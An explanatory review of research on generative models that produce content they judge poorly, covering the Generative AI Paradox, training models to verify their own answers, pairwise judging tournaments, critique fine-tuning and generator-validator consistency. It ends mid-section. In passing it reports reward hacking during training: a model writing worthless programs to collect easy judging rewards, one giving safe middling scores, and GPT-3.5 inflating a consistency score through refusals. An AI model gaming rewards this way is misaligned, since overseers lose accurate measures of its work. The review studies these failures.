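# Remedies for generative models that produce content they cannot judge

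## What it means for a model to produce what it cannot judge

Generative models are computer systems that learn from large collections of existing work and produce new work of the same kind. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write text, and image generators make pictures from written descriptions. Either kind can produce something that would take a person real skill, yet the same model, or a related one, may wrongly answer a simple question about the result. Researchers have proposed several remedies based on different ideas of what has gone wrong, so the fault needs a careful description first.

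West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for a two-paragraph story about three people building a house. The paper's first version (2023) prints the whole exchange. In the story, an architect called Bob and his two friends spend years "saving money and sketching designs". Bob then sketches a country house, and the three of them build it. When the researchers asked how many times Bob had sketched the house, GPT-4 said once, despite the earlier years of sketching. When they asked what the friends probably did on their last break before the house was done, it said they sat on the raw framework, which walls and a roof would have covered by then.

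These questions illustrate the fault but don't show how common it is, because the researchers wrote them by hand and looked for simple ones that GPT-4 got wrong. They also marked some answers strictly. For example, they counted it as an error to put the plumbing after the walls and roof, although the story mentions them in that order. The paper's main evidence comes from larger tests.

### Generation and two kinds of understanding

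West and colleagues use "generation" to mean producing content that satisfies a request. People or programs can score that content directly. Understanding produces no such content, so the paper tests for its effects in two ways.

Selective understanding is the ability to pick the right answer from a set of candidates. A model that can write "Ottawa" when asked for the capital of Canada should also be able to pick Ottawa from a list that includes Toronto and London. Interrogative understanding is the ability to answer questions about content the model has produced, much as a student defends an essay in an oral exam. The questions about Bob's sketches test interrogative understanding.

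The paper's hypothesis compares models with people:

$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(m_g, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(m_u, t) > \epsilon$$

Here *t* is a task, *g* is a score for generation, *u* is a score for understanding, and ε is a margin large enough to matter. The model *m_g* generates and the model *m_u* judges; they may be the same model. The formula means that a person who produces work as good as the model's on some task will judge such work better than the model does, by a clear margin. It does not compare the model's judging with its own generating, and a good deal of later confusion comes from reading it as if it did.

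### What the 2023 experiments found

For text, the team tested GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, both now long out of date, between July and September 2023. The tests used 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarising, common sense and logical inference. On each dataset, a model first wrote answers, which crowd workers marked as acceptable or not, and then tried to choose the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them, and on 7 datasets both models did. Workers who compared answers side by side often preferred GPT-4's to the human-written ones, usually because they found them longer, more elegant or more informative.

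The formula describes one person who both generates and judges, but nobody in the human comparison was measured on both. The human generators were whoever wrote the datasets' reference answers, and the judges were crowd workers. The judging score was also the majority vote of three workers who had passed a qualifying round. This is a higher standard than one ordinary reader's judgment, which may explain some of the gap.

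The shortfall grew when the wrong options became harder to spot. The team created wrong options for XSUM, a dataset of summaries, and for FaithDial, a dataset of replies that must stick to a given text. An easy wrong option was a correct response to some other text. To make a hard one, the researchers swapped up to two names or other entities in the source text for similar ones from the same document, then had GPT-4 write a response from the altered version. The result read well but contained a false detail. GPT-4 chose the right summary 100% of the time against easy options and 19% of the time against hard ones, while people stayed accurate on both.

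Each question had one right option and three wrong ones, so random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4's score of 19% therefore suggests that it favoured the false summaries. It may have missed the swapped details. But GPT-4 had written the false summaries and a person had written the true one, so it may instead have preferred its own prose. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

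The interrogative tests used the datasets in reverse. For instance, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to pick the best summary of that article. Both made frequent mistakes about their own text, and people who read the same text did better. Testing the hypothesis requires a comparison with people answering questions about their own writing, but the paper assumes their accuracy would be near-perfect and does not measure it. That assumption is reasonable for simple questions.

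For pictures, Midjourney, a commercial image generator, produced the images, and separate models judged them. The judges were CLIP and OpenCLIP, which score how well a picture fits a caption and were used to choose between two pictures. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, Midjourney succeeded on 62.6%, the best OpenCLIP model chose correctly 84.5% of the time, and people chose correctly every time. These figures show that the models judged pictures less well than people did. They cannot show that Midjourney misjudges its own pictures, because it was not used to judge any. Testing that would require a model that can both take pictures as input and generate them.

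### Measuring against people, or against the model itself

West and colleagues compare a model with a person, while much of the later work compares a model's judging with its own generating. The same model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. Suppose a model gets 60 questions in 100 right when it writes one answer to each, and 70 right when it writes several and picks one. It judges better than it generates. But if a person who could also answer 60 unaided would pick the right candidate on 95, the model judges badly compared with that person.

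Something like this happened in the paper's own tests. On DrawBench, the judging score was well above the drawing score and well below the human one. The first comparison is loose, because guessing between two pictures would score 50%. Collie, a benchmark of writing tasks with exact constraints, provides a cleaner case. One task asks for a ten-word sentence whose third, seventh and tenth words are "soft", "beach" and "math". GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its sentence met the constraints than at meeting them. West and colleagues suggest that precise constraints are easy to check but hard to write under.

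A model has a generation-understanding gap when it is worse at judging or answering questions about a kind of content than its ability to produce that content would suggest. That expectation comes from experience with people, and Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why it may be wrong for models. Exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways, so a person who answers certain key questions correctly must have grasped it. Models may misunderstand in ways no person would. The seven models in the study defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they got more than a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, and they failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example. Because the models failed at both tasks, these results don't fit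 neatly into a simple division between producing and judging.

The self yardstick relies on sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, draws one, and repeats the process, so the same question can yield different answers on different tries. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, sampled several answers from a model and scored one at random to get its generation score. They then had the model choose the best of its answers and scored that choice. The difference between the two scores shows whether judging helped, and in 54 of their 56 experiments it gave no statistically reliable improvement. West and colleagues always placed a correct answer among the options, but a model choosing from its own samples may not have a correct answer among them. The same is true when a model tries to improve its own work.

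When judging does add something, researchers speak of a generation-verification gap. The term comes from work on self-improvement and reinforcement learning, and it names the opposite case to the one West and colleagues describe: a model checks answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it as the gain from filtering a model's answers:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

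*J(f)* is the average quality of the answers from a generator *f*. The verifier *g* judges each answer by giving it a score *û*, and the function *w* turns scores into weights, for example 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The gap is positive when the answers kept are better on average than the unfiltered ones. When *f* and *g* are the same model, the formula measures self-verification, in which a model judges its own answers.

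A positive gap can be put to use through best-of-N, in which a system generates N answers to a question and keeps the one the verifier rates highest. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap in nearly the same terms, as positive whenever the answer chosen from *n* candidates is right more often than a single generated answer.

Whether the gap is positive may depend on what the model has to judge. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, divide the cases into three classes:

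- **Factual.** A model may accept that Paris is the capital of France and still fail to name the capital when someone asks. Answers are plainly right or wrong, and researchers can trace the ability to particular sentences in the training data.
- **Computational.** Checking a solution to a puzzle or an equation often takes far less work than finding one. Answers are again right or wrong, but the skill draws on training examples too scattered to trace.
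- **Aesthetic.** Plenty of readers recognise that Shakespeare wrote well and could not write a line of it themselves. There is no objective score, and the source of the ability in the training data is vaguer still.

Davidson and colleagues interpret the 2023 results as a reversal of the usual gap, on a different class of task from the factual ones they study. They say it is an open question why the two sets of results point in opposite directions. Part of the reason must be that the studies compare judging with different baselines. Finding that a model judges worse than people does not contradict finding that a model judges better than it writes, as GPT-4 does on Collie. The results of Jiang and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because they compare a model's judging with its own generation and still find no dependable advantage for judging. Later measurements also point in both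 directions.

### Suggested causes

West and colleagues offer several explanations but test none of them. Their main explanation is that a generative model is trained to reproduce the kind of data it has seen, so training rewards understanding only where it helps with that. They argue that human learning probably pushes people beyond reproducing what they see and hear.

A second explanation is that a language model imitates a medium, the writing of very many authors, and so tends towards text that looks right overall rather than text that gets right the details a question might depend on. The story about the house fits this description well. The quantity of text a model has seen may matter too. The paper estimates that an average person would need over 32 years to read all of Wikipedia, so a model may be able to reuse solutions it has already seen where a person would have to reason. Finally,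 the paper cites economic pressure. People find generation harder than judging and value it more, so they may favour designs that are good at it.

Jiang and colleagues later reported that their effect does not appear in the FLAN family of models, which they class as non-autoregressive, meaning that the models did not learn purely by predicting each next word from the words before it. This finding supports the first explanation, which is based on the training objective, but only weakly, because model families also differ in many other ways.

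The paper devotes one sentence to remedies, which follow from its list of causes, and tests none of them. It suggests different training objectives, limits on memorising so that models have to reason, and stronger incentives for researchers to work on understanding.

### Four remedies and what they assume

Most of the remedies researchers have since tested involve further training. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that its behaviour shifts towards them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses scores instead of examples. The model writes several answers to a question, a program compares each with a known solution, and training makes the matching answers more likely. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, credit this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics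 and programming, but add that even the most powerful models often cannot check their own answers reliably. The reward usually goes to correct answers, so the model gets no direct practice at judging them.

The first remedy is to give the model practice at judging. Chen and colleagues keep the same training setup and reward the model for correctly judging its own solution. This discriminative training teaches a model to tell right answers from wrong ones. It assumes that judging is a learnable skill that ordinary training neglects, and of the remedies it is closest to the explanation that West and colleagues put first.

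A second approach treats the fault as inconsistency. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, report that in September 2023 ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The model could evidently produce the right answer but failed to recognize it when the form of the question changed. To fix this, they collect answers together with the model's verdicts on them, keep the pairs that agree, and fine-tune the model on those. The method needs no answer key, but it relies on agreement being a sign of correctness, and a model can give a wrong answer and then judge it correct.

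Other researchers leave the generator unchanged and use a separate verifier, often another model trained separately, to judge its output. They don't need to explain why the generator judges badly, but they do assume that the verifier can catch the generator's mistakes. It will not do so if both share the same blind spots.

The last remedy uses a program, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker, instead of a model to check the output. The cause of the fault hardly matters then, because no model has to judge anything, but someone must be able to state exactly what counts as correct. That is possible for arithmetic, computer code and formal proofs, but nobody has managed it for a story about three friends and a house.

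## Training the model to judge its own answers

This remedy is based on the idea that models judge badly because ordinary training never rewards them for judging. Two models that solve the same problems receive the same reward, even if only one of them can tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this diagnosis. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, to solve mathematics problems, then had each model judge its own solutions. The smallest solved 24.0% of the problems and correctly judged 26.8% of its solutions. The other two solved 32.5% and 41.7%, and correctly judged 35.8% and 46.6%. A model that accepted all its solutions would be right as often as it solved the problems, and these models did only slightly better.

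Such a model may appear to check its work and still miss an error. One problem asked for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. A model trained only to solve problems answered 222, wrote "Let's verify", confirmed that 222 is divisible by 2 and by 3, and kept its answer, even though a multiple of 30 must also end in 0. A model of the same size that had practiced judging answers gave the correct answer, 2220, and checked the last digit.

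### How the practice works

Chen and colleagues, whose method the previous section introduced, remove the reward for solving altogether. Each round of their training has five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and labels it right or wrong.
3. The program discards answers that are malformed, too long or lack a single final result. It also drops any problem on which every answer was wrong, because such problems are usually too hard for the model to learn from.
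4. From the rest, it selects a batch that covers many different problems and contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
5. The model receives each problem with one of these answers and writes several verdicts on it. A verdict earns a reward if it matches the label.

The next round uses fresh answers from the updated model. Without the balancing in step 4, the model could get most of the reward by always giving the more common verdict, because its answers are mostly wrong early in training and often mostly right later.

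The rewards change the model through an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. For the *j*-th verdict on answer *i*, it calculates an "advantage":

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon_{\text{norm}}}$$

Here *r* is the reward for that verdict, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model.

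Suppose the model judges a wrong solution eight times, rejecting it twice and accepting it six times. If a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a mistaken one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each rejection gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each acceptance gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so training makes both the rejection and the reasoning that led to it more likely. If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that solution, even if all eight are mistaken.

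### What the judging practice changed

Chen and colleagues used three versions of Qwen2.5 that had already learned to follow instructions. The versions had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (1.5B, 3B and 7B), which are the numbers set during training. For each size, the team trained one copy only to solve problems and another only to judge, for 1,000 steps each. The team then tested how well the models solved problems on six mathematics benchmarks and how well they judged solutions to benchmark problems as right or wrong. The last column of the table gives the length of the answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

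| Model | Extra training | Correct verdicts | Problems solved | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 45.6% | not given | not given |
| 1.5B | Solving | 46.0% | 20.2% | 1,604 |
| 1.5B | Judging | 62.3% | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3B | None | 59.8% | not given | not given |
| 3B | Solving | 55.2% | 28.5% | 3,273 |
| 3B | Judging | 65.7% | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7B | None | 64.5% | not given | not given |
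| 7B | Solving | 68.8% | 38.9% | 4,458 |
| 7B | Judging | 69.5% | 38.4% | 1,152 |

Training on judging improved the models' verdicts at all three sizes. The paper's main claim is that training on solving does not improve them, and this holds for the two smaller models. At 7B, however, training on solving alone scored only 0.7 points lower than training on judging. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the 7B model gives the claim the least support and is the most like the models people use.

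All the solutions in the verdict test also came from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so the table shows whether the models became better judges in general, but not whether they can judge their own answers. Chen and colleagues also tracked the 1.5B model's verdicts on its own answers during training. These improved when the model practiced judging but not when it practiced solving. The paper does not give the share of correct solutions in the verdict test, so readers cannot calculate what a model would have scored by accepting all of them.

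Models rewarded only for judging answers during this training solved about as many problems on average as models rewarded only for solving them, and their answers were much shorter. At 7B, they used about a quarter as many tokens. The results varied by benchmark. On AIME 2025, a set of hard American competition problems, the 7B model trained on judging got 11.7% and the one trained on solving got 18.1%. On MATH500, a broader set of 500 problems, the model trained on judging got 74.7% and the one trained on solving got 70.9%.

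Training on judging matched training on solving, but that is less impressive where training on solving achieved little. The main comparison has no scores from before training, but Liu and colleagues tested the same instruction-following models and got 37.5%, 61.0% and 73.8% on MATH500. After Chen and colleagues trained them on solving, the models scored 53.7%, 59.6% and 70.9%. The two teams sampled answers differently, so small differences mean little, but at 3B and 7B it seems that training on solving did not improve scores on this benchmark. It helped more on the competition problems. At 7B, the AIME 2024 score was 10.0% in Liu and colleagues' test of the original model, 16.3% after training on solving and 19.4% after training on judging.

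Chen and colleagues think the trained models write less because they notice errors sooner and skip empty checks like the one on 222. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked models to continue the solutions. The model trained on judging recovered from the mistakes far more often than the original model, while training on solving helped only slightly. The gains in problem solving also have a simpler possible explanation. A model can judge an answer to a mathematics problem by solving the problem itself and comparing results, so rewarding correct verdicts may partly reward correct solving.

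*JudgeRLVR* (2026) supports the finding about length. It trains a model first to judge answers and then to solve problems, and reports a better trade-off between quality and length than training on solving alone. During the second stage, words that signal a change of course became much rarer in the model's answers.

### Training on both skills

If judging and solving teach a model different things, it should gain from practising both. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of combining them. Mixing both in every step gave average solving scores of 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2% for the three model sizes, no better than solving alone at 3B and worse at 7B. Training on judging for 400 steps and then on solving gave 21.6%, 29.1% and 38.7%. Alternating between the two throughout gave 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, which beat solving alone by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points. The gains are modest, and the judging phases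 add to the computation needed for training.

Liu and colleagues had used the mixed approach earlier. Their model writes solutions, then receives some of them back with the marking rules and must predict the mark the program gave. Both tasks count towards the same training update. With the judging task added, the smallest model judged 74.5% of its own answers correctly, up from 26.8%. The two larger models reached 74.3% and 69.2%. Problem solving improved by about a point or less.

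Most of the rise to 74.5% may come from the model rejecting more answers rather than judging them better. A model that solves few problems can score well as a judge by rejecting nearly everything. The table compares the trained 1.5B model's score as a judge with the best score possible from giving the same verdict every time. The last column is calculated from the share of problems solved, and is approximate because answers without a properly marked final result receive a separate mark.

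| Benchmark | Problems solved | Correct verdicts | Best constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 75.9% | 54.6% (accept all) |
| AMC 2023 | 27.5% | 70.6% | 72.5% (reject all) |
| OlympiadBench | 19.8% | 74.9% | 80.2% (reject all) |
| Minerva | 17.2% | 66.0% | 82.8% (reject all) |
| AIME 2024 | 2.9% | 85.0% | 97.1% (reject all) |

The model clearly beat giving every answer the same verdict only on MATH500. The 7B model clearly beat this baseline on MATH500 and AMC and narrowly beat it on OlympiadBench, but it too fell short on Minerva and AIME. Training usefully stopped these models from accepting every answer, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved less than the averages suggest. Liu and colleagues also observed that verdict rewards rose faster than solving rewards during training, which they take as a sign that judging is easier to learn. The same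 problem applies here, since a weak model can also learn quickly that its answers are usually wrong.

In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) observed the opposite habit early in training, when the models marked nearly all their answers as correct. Their method has the model write its answer and a verdict on it in one go. A right answer earns 1 with a right verdict and 0.5 with a wrong one. A wrong answer that the model correctly marks as wrong earns 0.25, and everything else earns nothing. The models' verdict rewards still rose at first, because their answers were getting better. The models started to pick out their own errors only when that improvement slowed.

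This design needed 51% to 71% of the training time of Liu and colleagues' method and produced better judges. Average verdict accuracy was 79.8%, 77.0% and 73.7% for the three model sizes. On MATH500, AMC and OlympiadBench, all three models beat a judge that always gives the same verdict, which is stronger evidence of skill than average accuracy. None of them beat that baseline on Minerva or AIME.

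Another way to test a judge is to use its verdicts to choose among several answers to the same question. A judge that rejects every answer is no help in choosing. Liu and colleagues used their models' verdicts to weight a vote among four answers, which added 1.9 points to ordinary majority voting at 7B and 0.2 at 3B. Chen and colleagues' 1.5B judge added 1.2 points on MATH500, 1.4 on OlympiadBench and nothing on Minerva. It also added 3.4 points on AIME 2025, which amounts to one problem out of 30. These gains are small, perhaps partly because the judge sees only one answer at a time.

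### Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models judge much better when they compare two answers side by side. A score out of ten has no fixed meaning without another answer for comparison, so a model tends to give high scores to anything plausible. On one programming problem, a model gave full marks to 12 of its 16 solutions. The system had to choose among those 12 and picked one that was too slow to pass. When the model compared solutions in pairs, the faster method stood out. On another problem, only one of the 16 solutions was correct. Scored alone, it got 8 out of 10 while a wrong one got 10, but the correct solution won its head-to-head comparisons.

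Comparing every pair would be expensive, since 16 answers make 120 pairs. The team's method therefore runs a tournament with a fixed budget, usually one to three comparisons for each answer in the pool. In each comparison the model rates both answers from 1 to 10, and the size of the difference determines how much the result counts:

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9}, \tau\right), \qquad \mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

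Here *r* is a rating, *τ* is a small minimum weight, and *v* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. An answer's overall score *μ* is its weighted share of wins. Suppose an answer beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7. Its unweighted win rate is 0.5, but the win has a weight of 6/9 and the loss only 1/9 (if *τ* is no higher than that), so *μ* is about 0.86.

The tournament first compares every answer a minimum number of times, so that one unlucky result cannot eliminate a good answer. It then uses the remaining comparisons to pair answers that have similar scores and have not yet been compared with each other, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because another comparison is most informative when scores are close. With one model on a set of recent programming problems, the tournament reached 76.3% accuracy, against 72.5% with random pairing.

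Without extra training, comparing pairs beat scoring answers one at a time on every benchmark for which Singh and colleagues give separate figures. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B rose from 66.1% to 73.3%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 39.4% to 46.1%. In a test on real software, using pairwise comparison to choose among eight candidate patches from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 33.3% of the reported problems, compared with 28.3% for single scores and 26.3% for taking the first patch. Pairwise judging can use more calls to the model than single scoring, but it also did better when both used the same number. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming problems with pairs and 33% with single scores.

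Singh and colleagues then trained a model to make these comparisons while it was also learning to write programs. They used the same basic algorithm as Chen and colleagues but subtracted only the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. The first attempts went wrong in two instructive ways:

- **Safe scores.** The model learned to give every program a middling score, which was never badly wrong and never useful. The team fixed this by rewarding a score only if it fell within 0.2 of the truth, on a scale where a wrong program is 0 and a correct one is 1.
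- **Empty programs.** When both programs in a pair could be wrong, the model could earn easy judging rewards by writing worthless programs and then marking them as worthless. The team fixed this by using only pairs with at least one correct program.

Any method that rewards one model for both producing and judging work risks the second failure, because bad work is easy to judge.

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 150 steps. For comparison, they trained one copy only to write programs and another to write programs and score them one at a time. For each problem, the copy trained only on writing produced eight programs, while the other two each produced four programs and four judgments.

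When each model chose among 16 answers, the one trained on pairs scored 6.5 to 7.3 points higher on three programming benchmarks than the one trained on single scores. However, each model chose answers by the method it had practised, and much of the gap may come from that method. Before training, the same starting model had already scored 4.3 and 6.7 points higher on two of these benchmarks when it chose by pairs instead of single scores. The comparison with standard training is cleaner because both models used the tournament, and the model trained on pairs still scored higher on all three benchmarks. Its first attempts at writing programs also scored 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 points higher, although it had practised on half as many programs. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that practice at judging can help a model produce better answers.

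### Why the judge needs current answers

A model's mistakes change as it learns, so a judge trained on old answers learns to catch errors the model no longer makes and gets no practice on the new ones. Singh and colleagues tested this by training another copy on comparisons between programs the original model wrote before training. That copy did worse on all three benchmarks than the copy that judged its own latest programs.

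Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with answers that another copy of the model had written at the end of ordinary training. The model's problem solving hardly changed, but it judged answers considerably less accurately. Two teams have found the same effect on different tasks, so it is one of the better-supported results in this area. It also makes the remedy less convenient, because developers can't prepare one set of judging exercises and reuse it for every model.

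### Learning to write critiques

A right-or-wrong label gives a model little information about what went wrong. *Critique to Verify* (2025) identifies this as the main difficulty in training verifiers, and proposes giving a small model the known solution and having it write explanations of the errors. Other researchers have trained models directly on written critiques.

In *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), Wang, Yue and Chen had OpenAI's GPT-4o critique answers of mixed quality to 50,000 questions, mostly on mathematics. They then trained models to reproduce each critique from the question and answer. For comparison, they trained versions the usual way, on answers, including answers written by GPT-4o. On six mathematics benchmarks, the critique-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1%, against 50.4% for the best answer-trained version. Two other models gained 10.4 and 3.5 points. The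 critiques were longer than the answers, but training on shorter critiques still gave 55.2%.

These gains came despite errors in the training critiques. The team found errors in about 20% of the 50 GPT-4o critiques it inspected, such as a missed mistake or an objection to a correct step. Training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave a lower score, 52.0%, so better critiques would probably help.

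When Wang and colleagues asked the critique-trained model to check its own answers and try again if it found an error, its scores fell in nearly every setting they tried. At a setting with little randomness, accuracy on MATH fell from 78.8% to 77.9% when the model critiqued its answer in a separate step, and to 77.2% when it did all the steps in one pass. On a problem asking how many pairings are possible with four bowls and four glasses, the model approved a solution that gave 1 and, in another run, rejected a solution that correctly gave 16.

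Practising criticism had made the model better at solving problems, but it still could not criticise its own answers reliably. It had practised mainly on other models' answers, which fits the evidence that a model learning to judge needs to train on its own current answers. When the team instead trained it on critiques of solutions by the model it started from, its solving score was slightly lower, at 55.1%. They do not report whether its self-criticism improved.

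Wang and colleagues also found that adding ordinary training on answers made the critique-trained model worse. Mixing the two gave 54.8%, and using one after the other gave 51.6%. Chen and colleagues got gains from alternating the two, but they rewarded their model for solving problems in its own way, whereas Wang and colleagues trained theirs to imitate solutions from another source. Combining the two skills may work only when the model learns to solve problems from its own attempts.

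### Where the labels come from

Nearly all of this training depends on somebody already knowing the answers. Chen, Liu and Pan and their colleagues compare final results with known solutions, and Singh and colleagues run programs against prepared tests. The model learns to judge without help only because its training used correct judgments from outside. A matching final result is not enough for proofs, so DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) uses human-annotated data to train a model to judge them. Replacing outside labels with a model's own verdicts is a separate proposal with its own risks.

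When a task has no answer key, a stronger model can supply the labels. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write marking criteria, scores and suggested revisions for answers from several models, covering qualities such as clarity as well as correctness. It kept an example only if two other leading models gave the same score. A trained model with 9 billion parameters then reached a correlation of 0.96 with these reference scores, compared with 0.92 for GPT-5 itself. The correlation measures how well the small model learned its teachers' standards. If GPT-5 and the other two models share a blind spot, the small model will probably inherit it without lowering its correlation.

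Much of this evidence is also limited to small models. Chen, Liu, Pan, Singh, Wang, Du and their colleagues all trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Chen and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test larger ones. Since their 7B model learned to judge almost as well from practice at solving as from practice at judging, larger models may have less to gain from this remedy.

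None of these experiments tests interrogative understanding by questioning a model about its own answers. The models judged whether an answer was right, scored it or criticised it, but nobody asked them why a particular step was necessary or what would change if one of the numbers were different. When a method rewards only verdicts, a model could earn every reward by solving the problem again and comparing the final results, without following the solution it was judging.

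## Making the generator and the judge agree

A second remedy tries to do without an answer key by comparing the model's answers with its own verdicts on them. When an answer and its verdict conflict, one of them must be wrong. ChatGPT, for example, rejected its own correct answer to 7 + 8. If answers and verdicts tend to be wrong in different cases, an answer that the model both produces and accepts is more likely to be right, and making answers and verdicts agree should improve both.

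### A score that flattery cannot win

Li and colleagues, who reported the ChatGPT example, needed a way to measure generator-validator consistency before they could try to raise it. A model that calls every answer correct would get a perfect score on a simple test that asks it a question, asks whether its own answer is correct, and counts how often it answers yes. The team used two designs that prevent this.

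For three of their six tasks, a random choice decides whether the prompt asks for a right answer or a deliberately wrong one. The model then judges the answer without seeing which request produced it. The score for one question is

$$c = \mathbb{1}[\,r = v(x, g(x, r))\,]$$

Here *x* is the question, and *r* is 1 if the model is prompted for a right answer and −1 if it is prompted for a wrong one. *g* is the model's answer, and *v* is its verdict on that answer, 1 for "true" and −1 for "false". The score is 1 when the verdict matches the request and 0 when it doesn't, so a model whose verdict is always "true" scores about 50%.

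For the other three tasks, the model chooses between two options shown in random order. After rewriting "The economy is bad" as a joke, for instance, it sees the original and the joke labelled A and B and must say which is funnier. A model that always chose A would also score about 50%.

In June 2023, GPT-4 averaged 76% on the five tasks for which the team could score it. It scored about 95% on trivia questions and on rewriting sentences in a given style, but only 62% on a puzzle that requires changing one number in a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 to make the total 52. It scored 52%, barely better than guessing, on a task that tests whether a model keeps to an assigned persona when told to write something the persona would reject. Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, averaged 60% across all six tasks.

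GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4, at 79%, but this had little to do with sound judgment. On the persona task, GPT-3.5 often refused to write the text and named its persona in the refusal, so the persona was easy to identify afterwards. Without that task, GPT-4 scores higher. Singh and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this problem when their model wrote worthless programs because they were easy to judge.

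A low score can also come from weak generation rather than conflicting opinions. A model that tries to give a right answer, fails, and then correctly rejects its own attempt counts as inconsistent. This probably explains much of Alpaca-30B's inconsistency on the puzzle about changing one number. The model found a right answer 44% of the time but judged 97% of a separate set of sums correctly.

### Fine-tuning on pairs that agree

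To raise the score, Li and colleagues fine-tune the model on the pairs in which its verdict matches the request. The fine-tuned model then produces new pairs, and the process repeats. This resembles co-training, a 1998 method in which two classifiers use different parts of the same data and provide labels for each other.

Three rounds of this consistency fine-tuning raised Alpaca-30B's average consistency from 60% to 94%. A fairer starting figure is 65%, the original model's average when it wrote out its working on the two arithmetic tasks, as it did in the main experiment. Most of the remaining gain came in the first round, which reached 86%. Fine-tuning on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, left consistency at 63%, so the improvement came from the filter rather than the extra training. Training on one set of trivia questions also raised consistency on another set from 71% to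 86%.

Answers also became more accurate, which matters more to most users than agreement does. The table gives the share of correct answers and correct verdicts before training and after the first and third rounds. GPT-4 scored the answers on the last three tasks.

| Task | Answers: before | Round 1 | Round 3 | Verdicts: before | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 66.8% | 71.5% | 72.7% | 74.3% | 86.9% | 82.9% |
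| Changing one number | 44.1% | 63.1% | 47.5% | 97.0% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| Trivia | 66.3% | 67.1% | 67.5% | 65.4% | 69.1% | 69.6% |
| Keeping to a persona | 41.8% | 77.7% | 83.7% | 81.7% | 91.6% | 99.6% |
| Rewriting in a style | 89.2% | 92.2% | 88.4% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| Harmless replies | 75.4% | 86.6% | 83.7% | 85.7% | 96.2% | 96.7% |

Li and colleagues report an average gain of 14 points for answers and 8.5 for verdicts. The 14-point figure fits the best rounds better than the last round, round 3, after which the average gain in answers was 10 points. About 70% of that gain came from the persona task. On the number puzzle, the model lost nearly all of its gain, while its consistency stayed at 97%.

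The gain in consistency also depended on the form of the question. In the trivia results above, the model chose between two answers, and consistency rose from 80% to 96%. When it instead had to call a single answer true or false, as in the ChatGPT example, consistency rose only from 51% to 55%, so the training did little to fix the contradiction that motivated it. The accuracy of the model's verdicts improved by about four points in both cases, so Li and colleagues are right that the trends in accuracy are similar.

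### Agreement across many answers

A yes-or-no test on only the answers a model gives leaves out the other answers it could have given. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that the generator and the judge disagree on those too. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, accepted that a poodle is a mammal, yet gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of". Conversely, "fruit" was its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

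The team therefore gives every candidate answer two scores, one from each role:

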